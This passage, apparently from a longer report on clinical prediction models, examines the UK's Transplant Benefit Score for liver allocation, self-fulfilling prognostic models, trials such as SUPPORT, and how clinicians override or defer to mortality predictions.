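The VA uses its risk score to decide which veterans may need more support, whereas the UK uses predicted survival to decide who is first to be offered a donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public authority that allocates organs, has made this decision using the Transplant Benefit Score since March 2018. The score is a regression model fitted to the records of past patients. It is no closer to artificial intelligence than the intensive care scores of the 1980s, but it matters here because its output is used to allocate treatment. When one patient gets a liver, everyone else on the list keeps waiting, and some of them die before another suitable liver arrives.

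### How the score works

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, then to patients within each centre by estimated need. In 2013 the authority set up a working group to look for a better method. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group wanted to minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise patients' survival from the day they joined it.

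The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals. Offering each liver to the patient in greatest need keeps deaths on the list low, but the sickest patients may not live long after surgery. Offering it to the patient likely to live longest afterwards gets the most use from the liver but leaves more of the sickest to die waiting. The authority chose a third goal, benefit, which combines the two:

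score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The calculation covers five years. Each half comes from a survival regression, which usually has this form:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ)

S₀(t) is the share of a reference group still alive at time t. The Xs are facts about the patient and, for survival after a transplant, the donor. The βs are weights that raise or lower the patient's curve relative to the reference group's. Expected survival over five years is the area under the patient's curve. If a patient's chance of being alive falls in a straight line over five years, from 100% to 60% with a transplant or to 20% without one, her expected survival is 4 years with the transplant and 3 years without it. Her score is the difference, 1 year.

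The British Liver Trust describes the score more simply, though not quite accurately, as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. Without a transplant, a patient who would die in six months and one who would die in four years would both be dead at five years, but the first has much more time to gain from a transplant.

The software recalculates the scores for each donor, using 16 characteristics of the patient and six of the donor, although an ethics paper, *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, lists 21 and seven. The patient's characteristics include age, kidney function, sodium, bilirubin and previous abdominal surgery. Patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg are excluded, and the rest are ranked by score.

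#### How many transplants depend on it

The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Children and patients whose livers have suddenly failed have their own priority lists. The software also allocates a random tenth of the remaining livers from brain-dead donors to patients with less common conditions, in order of waiting time.

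NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. A little over a third of these (2,389) followed an offer to a named patient chosen by score. Coming first in the queue does not guarantee an operation, because the patient's centre can decline the liver. Sixty-nine patients had 11 or more offers in that time, and one had 34.

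### Why five years works against younger patients

A transplant can give a young adult several decades of life, but the score counts no more than five years of it. A hypothetical pair of patients shows the effect, assuming that neither would live beyond five years without a transplant:

| Expected survival in years | Patient aged 35 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| With the liver, whole lifetime | 30 | 12 |
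| With the liver, first five years only | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Score | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27 | 10.5 |

The older patient gets the liver, even though the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. The limit cuts an 18-year difference in survival after the operation to about four months. The choice then depends on how soon each patient would die without a transplant, and older patients with the same blood tests tend to die sooner.

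PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, says that the authority chose five years because it lacked longer data when it set up the scheme. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often leads to a transplant while they are still fairly young. The statement quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, who found that the effect could be so extreme that some older patients who were not ill enough to meet the UK's minimum criteria for joining the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

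The press took up the issue in 2023. That August, agediscrimination.info, a website on age discrimination law, summarized findings that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. The authority replied that it has to make hard choices and uses the system to save as many lives as possible.

Some evidence supports that reply. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients, death rates became similar across age groups, and fewer patients died soon after joining the list. Younger patients' longer wait therefore does not prove that more of them are dying than older patients, and it may partly reflect differences in disease and blood group. But waiting also causes harms that a survival model leaves out. One patient in the charities' statement, who received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to work by the second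 year.

Extending the limit would make the score favour younger patients. If the score counted the whole lifetime gain in the table, the 35-year-old would score 27 and the 65-year-old 10.5, and people over 60 would rarely rank first. Predictions for 20 or 30 years ahead would also be based on patients who had transplants decades ago, when care was worse. How many future years should count is a moral question, and the authority settled it, perhaps unintentionally, by using the follow-up data it had.

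### Patients with liver cancer

For patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, the score uses four extra inputs, including the number and size of their tumours. Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticized the score in a March 2023 letter in *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, and defended their criticism in a further letter that July. PSC Support and the other charities cite both letters when they describe an "unintended consequence" for liver cancer patients on the list. The charities say the authority has adjusted the algorithm to address it, but in April 2025 they were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

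Such a score could be wrong for these patients. Someone with a small tumour may have a liver that still works well, so judging by her blood tests, she can safely wait. The main danger is that the tumour will grow until a transplant can no longer cure her, and doctors will then take her off the list. If the records cover patients only while they are on the list, her later death will not be counted as a risk of waiting, and the model will underestimate how much she stood to gain from a transplant.

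Liver cancer patients made up 20% of adults joining the non-emergency list in the year before the scheme and 17% in 2024/25. These figures cover people who joined the list, not those who got a liver, so they are weak evidence of how liver cancer patients fared.

### Results and upkeep

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) evaluated the scheme's first two years in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse, so they concluded that the scheme had met its objectives.

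The improvement has not appeared in every year since the scheme began. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted part of this period, and four centres stopped adult transplants for a time in the winter of 2020–21. The authority also began sharing livers nationally when it introduced the score, and national sharing alone could have helped.

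The score has needed considerable maintenance. In September 2019, an untested change to the liver software went live alongside updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes. It altered the number of patients who appeared in the queue and was live for eight days. Later, statisticians refitted the model on newer records and got unexpected results. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes how they investigated the choice of reference year. The model uses the year a patient joined the list as an input, presumably because survival has improved over time, but the live score treated everyone as if they had joined in the earliest year of the data. An advisory group agreed to use the latest years, 2013 to 2016, instead.

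The updated estimates went live in October 2022, more than four years after launch. Seven months later, the authority set the weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. That input had been statistically significant, but significance alone doesn't make an input a good reason to move someone up or down a queue for a liver.

#### The review and the scheme in 2026

A formal review issued a draft report in September 2025. PSC Support's response, *NLOS*, cites recommendations for a score based on need, which would include quality of life and more clinical factors than the older UK severity score. The review also recommended that the new score not use age as an unadjusted variable, that patients be able to appeal, and that there be a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support was alarmed that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. It wanted centres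 to remain free to allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors had used that freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantaged.

That December, Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be a co-author of the *Lancet* critique. A month earlier, the authority's statisticians had been studying the likely impact of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The authority had accepted that the scheme needed to change, but in July 2026, more than three years after the critique, its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way it matches livers to patients.

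### Pandemic triage by risk of death

The Transplant Benefit Score is at least meant to estimate how much treatment will help. Many US plans for rationing intensive care during the pandemic would have relied heavily on the risk of death instead. They gave lower priority to patients with a high SOFA score, which measures organ failure, on the assumption that these patients were likely to die even with intensive care.

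In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) tested the score on 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. It overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, this error wrongly excluded 9.4% of Black patients from the highest-priority group. Leaving out creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, reduced the error. The same miscalibration would have led to some unnecessary conversations if a hospital had used the score to remind doctors to talk about dying, but in triage it could have denied patients a ventilator.

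### Why past records mislead

Better calibration alone would not make the risk of death a safe guide to treatment, because past records show how patients fared with the care they received. The asthma finding in the first section is the best-known example. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) traces it to a 1990s project that aimed to identify pneumonia patients at low enough risk to treat at home. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a logistic regression. But a simpler method that generated readable rules produced one under which asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Doctors on the project recognized that this reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma had received.

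The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the researchers chose the less accurate regression. Testing on held-out records would not have revealed the problem, because patients with asthma had a lower death rate in those records too.

Deleting asthma from the inputs would not reliably solve the problem either, since a model could partly reconstruct it from other facts in the record, such as an inhaler prescription. Caruana and colleagues instead built a model that shows the effect of each input as a graph, so that a doctor can find a dangerous pattern and correct it. This works only if someone recognizes the pattern as wrong. Asthma is an easy case because doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous.

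Waiting-list records can mislead in a similar way. To predict survival without a transplant, statisticians have to use the records of patients who kept waiting, and under the old system doctors had judged those patients less urgent. Suppose 100 patients have identical blood tests, and doctors give livers to the 30 who look worst. Without a transplant, 15 of those 30 would have died within a year. Of the 70 who keep waiting, seven die in that time. The true risk of dying within a year without a transplant is 22%, but the records of those who kept waiting show 10%. Statisticians can reweight the records to allow for this, but only if the records contain whatever made the 30 patients look worse.

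### An accurate model that costs lives

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine what happens once a hospital acts on such a model. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy near the end of life, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing, and keeps the treatment for patients with the better outlook. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre ends up treating the patients who don't benefit and turning away the ones who would.

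An invented example shows why the centre might not notice. Of 100 patients with slow tumours, 70 survive with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast tumours, 50 survive with treatment and 30 without. The centre used to treat everyone.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 50 | 30 |
| All survivors | 120 | 100 |
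| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy costs 20 lives, and the model's AUC improves. Under the old policy, 120 patients survived and 80 died, which makes 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 3,500 pairs correctly (a slow-tumour survivor with a fast-tumour death) and 1,500 wrongly. The other 4,600 pairs are ties, because both patients have the same kind of tumour, and each tie counts as half:

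AUC before = (3,500 + 2,300) ÷ 9,600 = 0.60

Under the new policy, 100 patients survive and 100 die. The model now ranks 4,900 of 10,000 pairs correctly and 4,200 are ties:

AUC after = (4,900 + 2,100) ÷ 10,000 = 0.70

The centre has made the two groups' outcomes more different, so the groups are easier to tell apart. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

A policy that saves lives can also make the model less accurate. Suppose nobody used to have the treatment, and the centre now uses the same model to give it to high-risk patients, those with fast-growing tumours. Twenty more of them survive, 50 instead of 30, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that switches off models when they lose accuracy might then withdraw this one. Models meant to prompt a rescue, like Kaiser's, run this risk whenever they succeed, because a patient who survives thanks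 to an alert looks like a false alarm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This use assumes that aggressive treatment would be futile for those patients. If it would have helped some of them, their deaths without it will still make the assumption look correct.

#### What the theorem assumes

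The paper proves that such cases are possible, and describes exactly when they arise, in a deliberately simple setting. Treatment, outcome and the patient characteristic each have only two values. The hospital treats patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. There are three further assumptions:

- Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, it treats one group and not the other.
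- The mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment then changes, so any change in AUC must come from that group. If the hospital knows what it used to do and whom it now treats, it can work out whether the model helped or harmed patients:

| Before the model | With the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only the better prognosis treated | Harm | Benefit |
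| No one treated | Only the better prognosis treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only the worse prognosis treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only the worse prognosis treated | Harm | Benefit |

This result does not depend on the model's AUC on past records, so a model that was highly accurate before launch can be as harmful as a poor one. The researchers also simulated a range of treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help on average. Some policies were harmful while the AUC rose, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

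Hospitals seldom meet the assumptions. Most already treated some patients and not others before they had a model, as UK liver centres did, and the researchers leave that case to future work. The mix of patients can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as the VA found. The researchers recommend using the table only to look for harm after a hospital has introduced a model without a proper test, not to approve new models. The examples still show that a good AUC in live use doesn't prove a model is safe.

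#### Calibration can't prove that a model helps

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would not have distinguished harm from benefit. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive, and only 30% did, so it would have failed the check. But it would also have failed in the beneficial case, where it predicted that 30% would survive and 50% did.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model was well calibrated on past records, it can stay calibrated in use only if, for every group of patients, either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. A model that passes both checks has therefore had no effect on outcomes in this setting. For a model whose purpose is to change treatment, perfect calibration after launch would be a disappointing result.

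Retraining the model on the centre's latest records, the usual response to the alarm, can make things worse. The new model would predict 30% survival for patients with fast tumours, and 30% of them would survive. It would have an AUC of 0.70 and perfect calibration, and it would give doctors an even stronger reason to withhold the treatment. The new records wouldn't show that 20 more patients could have lived. Recalibration doesn't explain why the outcomes changed, and a centre that has stopped treating a group can't find out from its own records.

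In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that research on algorithmic fairness has focused on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to predictions that change the outcomes they predict. They think such predictions create new responsibilities for developers, organizations that use the models, and regulators. The radiotherapy example supports their argument, because a fairness audit could find the model equally accurate for men and women, or for Black and white patients, while it harmed patients in all of these groups.

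### Possible remedies and what they cost

#### Predicting the effect of treatment

A hospital that wants to decide whom to treat needs to know what treatment would change:

benefit of treatment = chance of survival if treated − chance of survival if untreated

In the radiotherapy example, the benefit is zero for slow tumours and 20 percentage points for fast ones, so doctors using a model that estimated it correctly would treat the patients with fast tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind, but building them requires either large, good randomized trials with detailed information about each patient or ordinary records in which researchers have measured everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Such trials are expensive, and hospital records are rarely that complete. The estimates are also harder to check, because each patient either has the treatment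 or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

The Transplant Benefit Score shows the limits of estimating how much a patient would gain from treatment. It subtracts predicted survival without a transplant from predicted survival with one, which protects against the simplest mistake, giving livers to people who would do well anyway. But its time limit leaves out most of a young patient's gain, and it relies on records in which doctors chose who got a transplant. No ethics committee would let researchers withhold transplants at random to get better data.

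#### Randomized trials

Researchers can instead test the whole policy by randomly giving some clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test. It doesn't depend on the theorem's assumptions, and if the model were harmful, more patients would die in the group whose clinicians had access to it, whatever its AUC.

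The main drawback of a trial is that it needs many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 30%, a trial would need about 93 patients with fast-growing tumours in each group. To detect a fall from 50% to 45%, it would need nearly 1,600 in each. These figures assume that researchers randomize individual patients; randomizing clinicians would require more patients. A trial also tests only one version of a model, used in one way, so the result may no longer apply if the hospital later retrains the model or changes the threshold.

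#### Keeping a group outside the model

A hospital can also permanently keep a random share of patients outside the model and treat them as it did before. It can then keep checking whether the model helps by comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. Their records, which the model has not influenced, would also solve a problem Stanford could face if it retrained its cancer model on patients the old version had selected.

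In the example, leaving out 10 of every 100 patients with fast tumours would lead to about two extra deaths if the model is beneficial, but would save two lives if it is harmful. The hospital can't know in advance whether the model will help or harm. It could start with a large group of left-out patients and shrink it as the evidence builds up, but if the group becomes too small, the hospital will miss later changes.

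A liver that goes to one patient is not available to another, so keeping some patients outside the score would change the chances of everyone else on the list. It would make more sense to randomize the livers. The UK's software already chooses at random between two lists for each liver, and the authority could use the same mechanism to offer some livers by the current score and others by the replacement that the review proposed. Researchers would then compare how long the recipients under each rule lived and, as far as possible, what happened to the patients each rule passed over. The authority would have to say openly that chance had helped decide which rule applied to a liver, and patients would have to accept that. But patients are already subject to one random choice, and adding this one would produce evidence about which rule saves more lives.

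## When clinicians overrule or ignore the prediction

The UK's liver score ranks patients automatically, and doctors can depart from its ranking only by declining an offered liver. Most of the other models in use have no effect until a clinician acts on their output. This is meant as a safeguard, since a doctor or nurse can overrule a bad prediction, but it also means that good predictions can go unused.

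### Survival estimates that changed nothing

Between 1992 and 1994, five US teaching hospitals ran a trial called SUPPORT to test whether seriously ill patients would get better care if their doctors knew their chances of survival. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports that the trial covered 4,804 adults with life-threatening diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors, by specialty, to an intervention (2,652 patients) or to usual care (2,152 patients).

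Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's estimated chance of surviving to each day of the next six months. They also received predictions of how resuscitation would turn out and how disabled the patient would be after two months. A trained nurse talked to patients, families and staff to find out what the patients wanted and to encourage planning.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, intervention against usual care (95% confidence interval) |
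|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (whether and when doctors wrote them) | 1.02 (0.90–1.15) |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 (0.99–1.49) |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |
| Reported pain | 1.15 (1.00–1.33) |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 (0.99–1.12) |

None of the five outcomes improved significantly. Doctors may have learned a little more about their patients' wishes, but discussions of resuscitation were about as common in the intervention group (40% of patients) as under usual care (37%).

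Poor accuracy was not obviously the problem. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) reports an AUC of 0.78 for six-month survival among the trial's patients. The model ranked patients by their chance of survival as well as their doctors did, and its calibration was slightly better. But an estimate no better than the doctor's own may not give her much new information, which may be part of the problem.

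Most prognostic reports also reached the care team on time. *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Murphy, Kreling and colleagues, 2000) gives the figure as 83% for reports due on the third day. Reports of the patients' own wishes were much harder to deliver. In the first week, the nurses had no report from the patient in 56% of cases, and only 39% of the remaining reports arrived on time. For about five patients in six, the team therefore had no timely report of their wishes from the patients themselves, although it often had one from a relative.

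In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) collected 11 explanations for why the intervention failed, including that doctors found the nurses too easy to ignore and that the whole approach was "too polite". They examined ten and judged each inadequate, though an explanation that is inadequate alone could still be part of the answer. Several of the researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they knew the trial well but were also judging their own work.

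The complaint about politeness looks stronger now than in 2000. Penn texted doctors asking them to have a particular conversation with a particular patient that day, and recorded conversations increased. Doctors in SUPPORT got more information and help, but they could carry on as before without having to decline anything.

### Three ways for a prediction to have no effect

SUPPORT's result could mean that doctors didn't read the estimates, that they read them and disagreed, or that they agreed but treated the patient as they would have anyway. People often call all three "override", but a doctor can't overrule an estimate she hasn't seen. Each problem needs a different response. If doctors don't read the estimates, hospitals need a better way to deliver them. If doctors disagree with the estimates, hospitals need to check which were right. If doctors agree but don't act, they may lack time,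 or there may be nothing useful to do.

Many alert systems record when a clinician dismisses an alert, but a log of dismissals is a poor guide to which of these happened:

| What happened | What the log contains | What else the hospital would need to record |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician thought about the flag and rejected it | A dismissal | Her own estimate of the risk, and her reason |
| She never saw the flag | Nothing, or a dismissal if she closed it unread | When the flag appeared, to whom, and whether anyone opened it |
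| She agreed but did nothing | Nothing, or an acceptance | Orders, notes and treatment over the next few days |

At City of Hope, social workers never saw the alerts in charts they didn't open, and a log of responses would have counted doctors' unsigned consultation orders as agreement. Similarly, an unticked opt-out box at Penn could mean that the doctor agreed or that she didn't open the page.

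Asking for an estimate and a reason at every flag would annoy busy clinicians, who would soon just pick the first reason on the menu. A hospital could instead ask at a random 10% of flags. The software can record the other items without extra work for clinicians.

#### A list that nobody had to open

A pilot at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), shows how little a hospital can learn without these records. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a random forest that predicts whether a surgical patient will die in hospital. The original version had 58 inputs and an AUC of 0.93. The hospital could reliably supply only 32 of them before surgery, and with those the AUC was 0.87. The physical status rating that anaesthesiologists routinely give patients had an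 AUC of 0.81, though it is not meant to predict death.

From March 2022 to December 2023, the software put high-risk patients on a list in the record system. The hospital asked the anaesthesiologist covering unscheduled operations to review the list on weekdays, and about ten anaesthesiologists took turns. They could fill in a short survey about each patient, but the response rate was only 9.4%. They reported evaluating 260 cases and acting on 35 of them, such as by ordering more tests, treating a problem before surgery or recommending a type of anaesthetic.

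Deaths among high-risk patients did not change significantly. The results don't support the conclusion that anaesthesiologists overruled the model in 225 of 260 cases. Some may have agreed that the patient was likely to die but had no way to help. Wingert and colleagues acknowledge that this is a common difficulty with predictions of death. For the cases without a survey, nobody knows whether an anaesthesiologist looked at the list.

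Ignoring a flag would also usually have seemed right afterwards. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms, about 6% of flagged patients died. An anaesthesiologist who ignored every flag would have seen about 16 patients survive for each one who died, and could reasonably have concluded that the list was not worth opening.

Patients whose anaesthesiologists reported taking action had longer stays and more complications than the others. Wingert and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this difference. The anaesthesiologists probably took action for the sickest patients.

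### Who is right when they disagree?

Overriding a prediction is a mistake only if the clinician is wrong. *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time* (Gensheimer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared predictions from an early version of Stanford's cancer model with those of the treating doctors. Radiation oncologists had estimated the life expectancy of 899 people receiving radiotherapy for metastatic cancer in 2015 and 2016. The analysis covered 879 treatment courses in 685 of them, and half of the patients lived for less than a year.

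| Who or what made the prediction | AUC for one-year survival (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Treating physician | 0.72 (0.63–0.81) |
| Machine learning model | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) |
| Simple model using only performance status | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) |

The paper concludes that the machine learning model was more accurate than the physicians. But the physicians' confidence interval contains the model's, so the result is good evidence that the model was about as accurate and weaker evidence that it was better. Stanford HAI's *Machine Learning Boosts Cancer Prognosis* (2021) adds that combining the two sets of predictions gave the best results. Knaus and colleagues had found the same in SUPPORT, where adding the doctors' estimates to the model raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.82. Doctors evidently have information about their patients that the models lack.

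City of Hope's comparison is larger and more useful, because readers can work out what happened when the clinicians and the model disagreed. From December 2019, the hospital required its oncology clinicians to say, each time they ordered a new treatment for a patient with metastatic cancer, whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. Zachariah and colleagues paired 3,099 answers from 74 clinicians with predictions from the hospital's model, which was running silently, so neither could influence the other. They set the model's threshold so that it flagged the same share of the patients who died as the clinicians did, about 30%. Of all the patients the model flagged, 60% died within three months, compared with 35% of those the clinicians flagged.

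Combining those figures with the results for patients whom both flagged gives a rough death rate for each combination:

| | Clinician would not be surprised | Clinician would be surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 69% of about 86 | 55% of about 133 |
| Model did not flag the patient | 26% of about 316 | 10% of about 2,560 |

When the model and the clinician disagreed, the model's flags were correct about twice as often as the clinician's concerns. Letting clinicians cancel the model's flags would have removed 133 of them, more than half of which were correct. But ignoring clinicians would also have lost useful information. Among patients the model did not flag, 26% died if the clinician was worried, compared with 10% if the clinician wasn't.

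The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians because, as in Stanford's audit, a person can be unsurprised by a death without having expected it. A clinician who has just ordered a new cancer treatment may also be reluctant to say that the patient could die within three months.

The clinicians' correct warnings came a median of 37.5 days before death, compared with 28.5 days for the model's. When Zachariah and colleagues left out visits in the last 36 days of life, the clinicians' warnings were right about as often as the model's. Much of the model's advantage therefore came from recognizing people who were very close to death, when it is late to start planning.

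The clinicians answered the question more than once for 708 patients and changed their answer for only 31, although the correct answer changed for 155. A model that recalculates the risk after every blood test could be most useful for prompting doctors to reassess patients when they formed their opinion months ago.

### Why clinicians set the score aside

Before introducing a model to predict six-month mortality, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York interviewed 19 cancer clinicians, including oncologists, nurses and social workers. *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool* (Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the clinicians welcomed the idea. One social worker thought a score might make oncologists less optimistic about patients they had grown fond of.

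Some clinicians doubted that the score would be accurate. One oncologist wanted to see data on this before changing any decisions. Others worried, as Stanford's team did, that new treatments would make the predictions out of date. A hospital can answer these doubts by testing the model locally and showing clinicians the results.

Other objections would remain even if the model were perfect. Several clinicians feared that a prediction would distress patients who were not ready for it, and one oncologist said that doctors never want to take away hope. Another said that people with advanced cancer gradually recognize their own decline, and added, "I don't want to disturb the peace." A doctor who feels this way could believe the score and still not raise the subject. However, these interviews took place before anyone had used the model, so they record what clinicians expected to do.

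An experiment with invented patients comes closer to observing this. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists to read about three people with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each would live and said whether they would discuss advance care planning or refer the patient to palliative care. They then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it differed by no more than a third from a benchmark based on a published prognostic index.

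The accuracy of the oncologists' estimates rose from 55% to 76%, but their decisions barely changed. About two of 153 answers about planning changed, as did one of 153 about palliative care. For the patient with a poor prognosis, 98% of the oncologists already recommended planning, so few answers could change. Only 65% recommended it for the patient with a good prognosis, although guidelines recommend it for all three patients. Parikh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have stuck to their first decision, or that the new estimate was not different enough to matter. A hospital could easily mistake unchanged decisions like these for distrust of the algorithm, even though most of the oncologists' estimates had become accurate.

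The wording of the prediction also affected the accuracy of doctors' estimates. When the algorithm gave a range in months, 82% of estimates were accurate. When it only compared the patient's prognosis with those of the doctor's other patients, 57% were accurate, hardly more than with no prediction. A ranked list may help a doctor choose whom to talk to first, but it probably won't correct her estimate of how long they will live.

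### When clinicians follow the model too readily

Parikh and colleagues' experiment could not measure whether oncologists checked the algorithm's predictions or accepted them all without checking, because the algorithm was accurate by design. Every range it gave centred on the benchmark, so an oncologist who copied any number from the range would have been marked accurate.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 89 anaesthesia clinicians reviewed the records of 5,071 real surgical patients and predicted who would die within 30 days. The clinicians also saw a machine learning prediction for some of the patients, chosen at random. Agreement between clinicians and the model was 0.62 without the prediction and 0.75 with it, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.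 The clinicians' AUC for death was 0.78 without the prediction and 0.79 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The clinicians' predictions moved closer to the model's without becoming measurably better at identifying who would die. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a review, attributes the lack of improvement to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions, but anchoring can't fully explain it if agreement rose this much. Perhaps the model added little to what a careful reader could learn from the record, or the clinicians followed it for the wrong patients. Only 98 patients died, so the trial could also have missed a real improvement. Whatever the explanation, a hospital would have been misled if it had treated growing agreement as a sign that its staff were making better judgements.

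Parikh and colleagues describe experiments with deliberately wrong predictions, all of them about diagnosis from images. In one, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians diagnosed patients using chest images and a model. Accurate predictions made them more accurate, particularly when the model's output came with an explanation. When the researchers biased the model, explanations helped only modestly. In another study, 140 radiologists did worse after seeing inaccurate predictions, and experience did not explain who was affected, so having a hospital's most senior staff check predictions may not solve the problem. Some radiologists make the opposite mistake and trust their own intuition over an accurate model.

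Wrong mortality predictions may be harder to catch than wrong readings of a scan, which a radiologist can check by looking at the image again. A doctor who doubts that a patient has a 30% risk of dying within six months has nothing to check that would settle it. Researchers could test this by repeating Parikh and colleagues' experiment with some estimates deliberately set much too high or too low, using invented patients so that no one is harmed. This would show whether oncologists can tell good estimates from bad ones or shift their judgment towards whatever number they see.

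### When a human check adds safety

A check improves on the model only if the reviewer rejects wrong flags more often than right ones. Suppose a model produces 100 flags, 20 of them correct, and two reviewers each dismiss half:

| | No review | Reviewer who dismisses at random | Reviewer who can spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags dismissed | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct flags kept | 20 | 10 | 18 |
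| False alarms kept | 80 | 40 | 32 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% | 36% |

Both reviewers have the same number of dismissals in the log. But the first halved the false alarms and also dismissed the alerts for half of the patients who needed help. The hospital could have got the same result without her by deleting every other alert.

A clinician who reviews the model's prediction needs information the model lacks and time to use it. Kaiser's remote nurses, who read the chart, and RWJBarnabas's response teams, who see the patient, have both. A doctor who gets an unexplained score between appointments, with no time to open the chart, can add little beyond a first impression.

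Approval by silence is an even weaker check. Oncologists in the Tennessee palliative care trial let nine out of ten referrals go ahead, but they may have either agreed with them or not read the messages. This mattered less because patients could still refuse the appointment. If a hospital withheld treatment unless a doctor objected, a patient whose doctor missed the message might have no other protection.

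Reviewing flags also does nothing for patients the model has missed, such as those at Penn who stopped having blood tests during the pandemic. A doctor might have realized at once that one of them was seriously ill, but she had no flag to review. To catch these errors, staff have to be able to raise the alarm themselves, and the hospital has to treat their concern as seriously as a high score. Among City of Hope patients who worried their clinician but were not flagged by the model, 26% died, which is a good argument for taking clinicians' concern seriously.

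A hospital can test whether its reviewers help before anyone relies on them. During the silent period, it could ask them to judge a sample of flagged and unflagged patients, first without the score and then with it, and keep their answers from the staff treating those patients. The patients' outcomes would show which flags the reviewers were right to reject, which unflagged patients they were right to add, and whether seeing the score made their judgement better or worse. This is much harder to measure once the model is live, because accepting a flag changes the patient's care.

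## What patients are told and what they agree to

A doctor can disregard a prediction, but the patient usually can't object to it because nobody has told her it exists. A hospital could ask her permission to build a model with her records, run the model on her, or tell her the result. She might reasonably agree to some of these and not others. The woman with cancer and pneumonia from the first section might be glad to have software monitor her for signs that she is getting worse, but not want to hear that it puts her chance of dying within six months at 40%.

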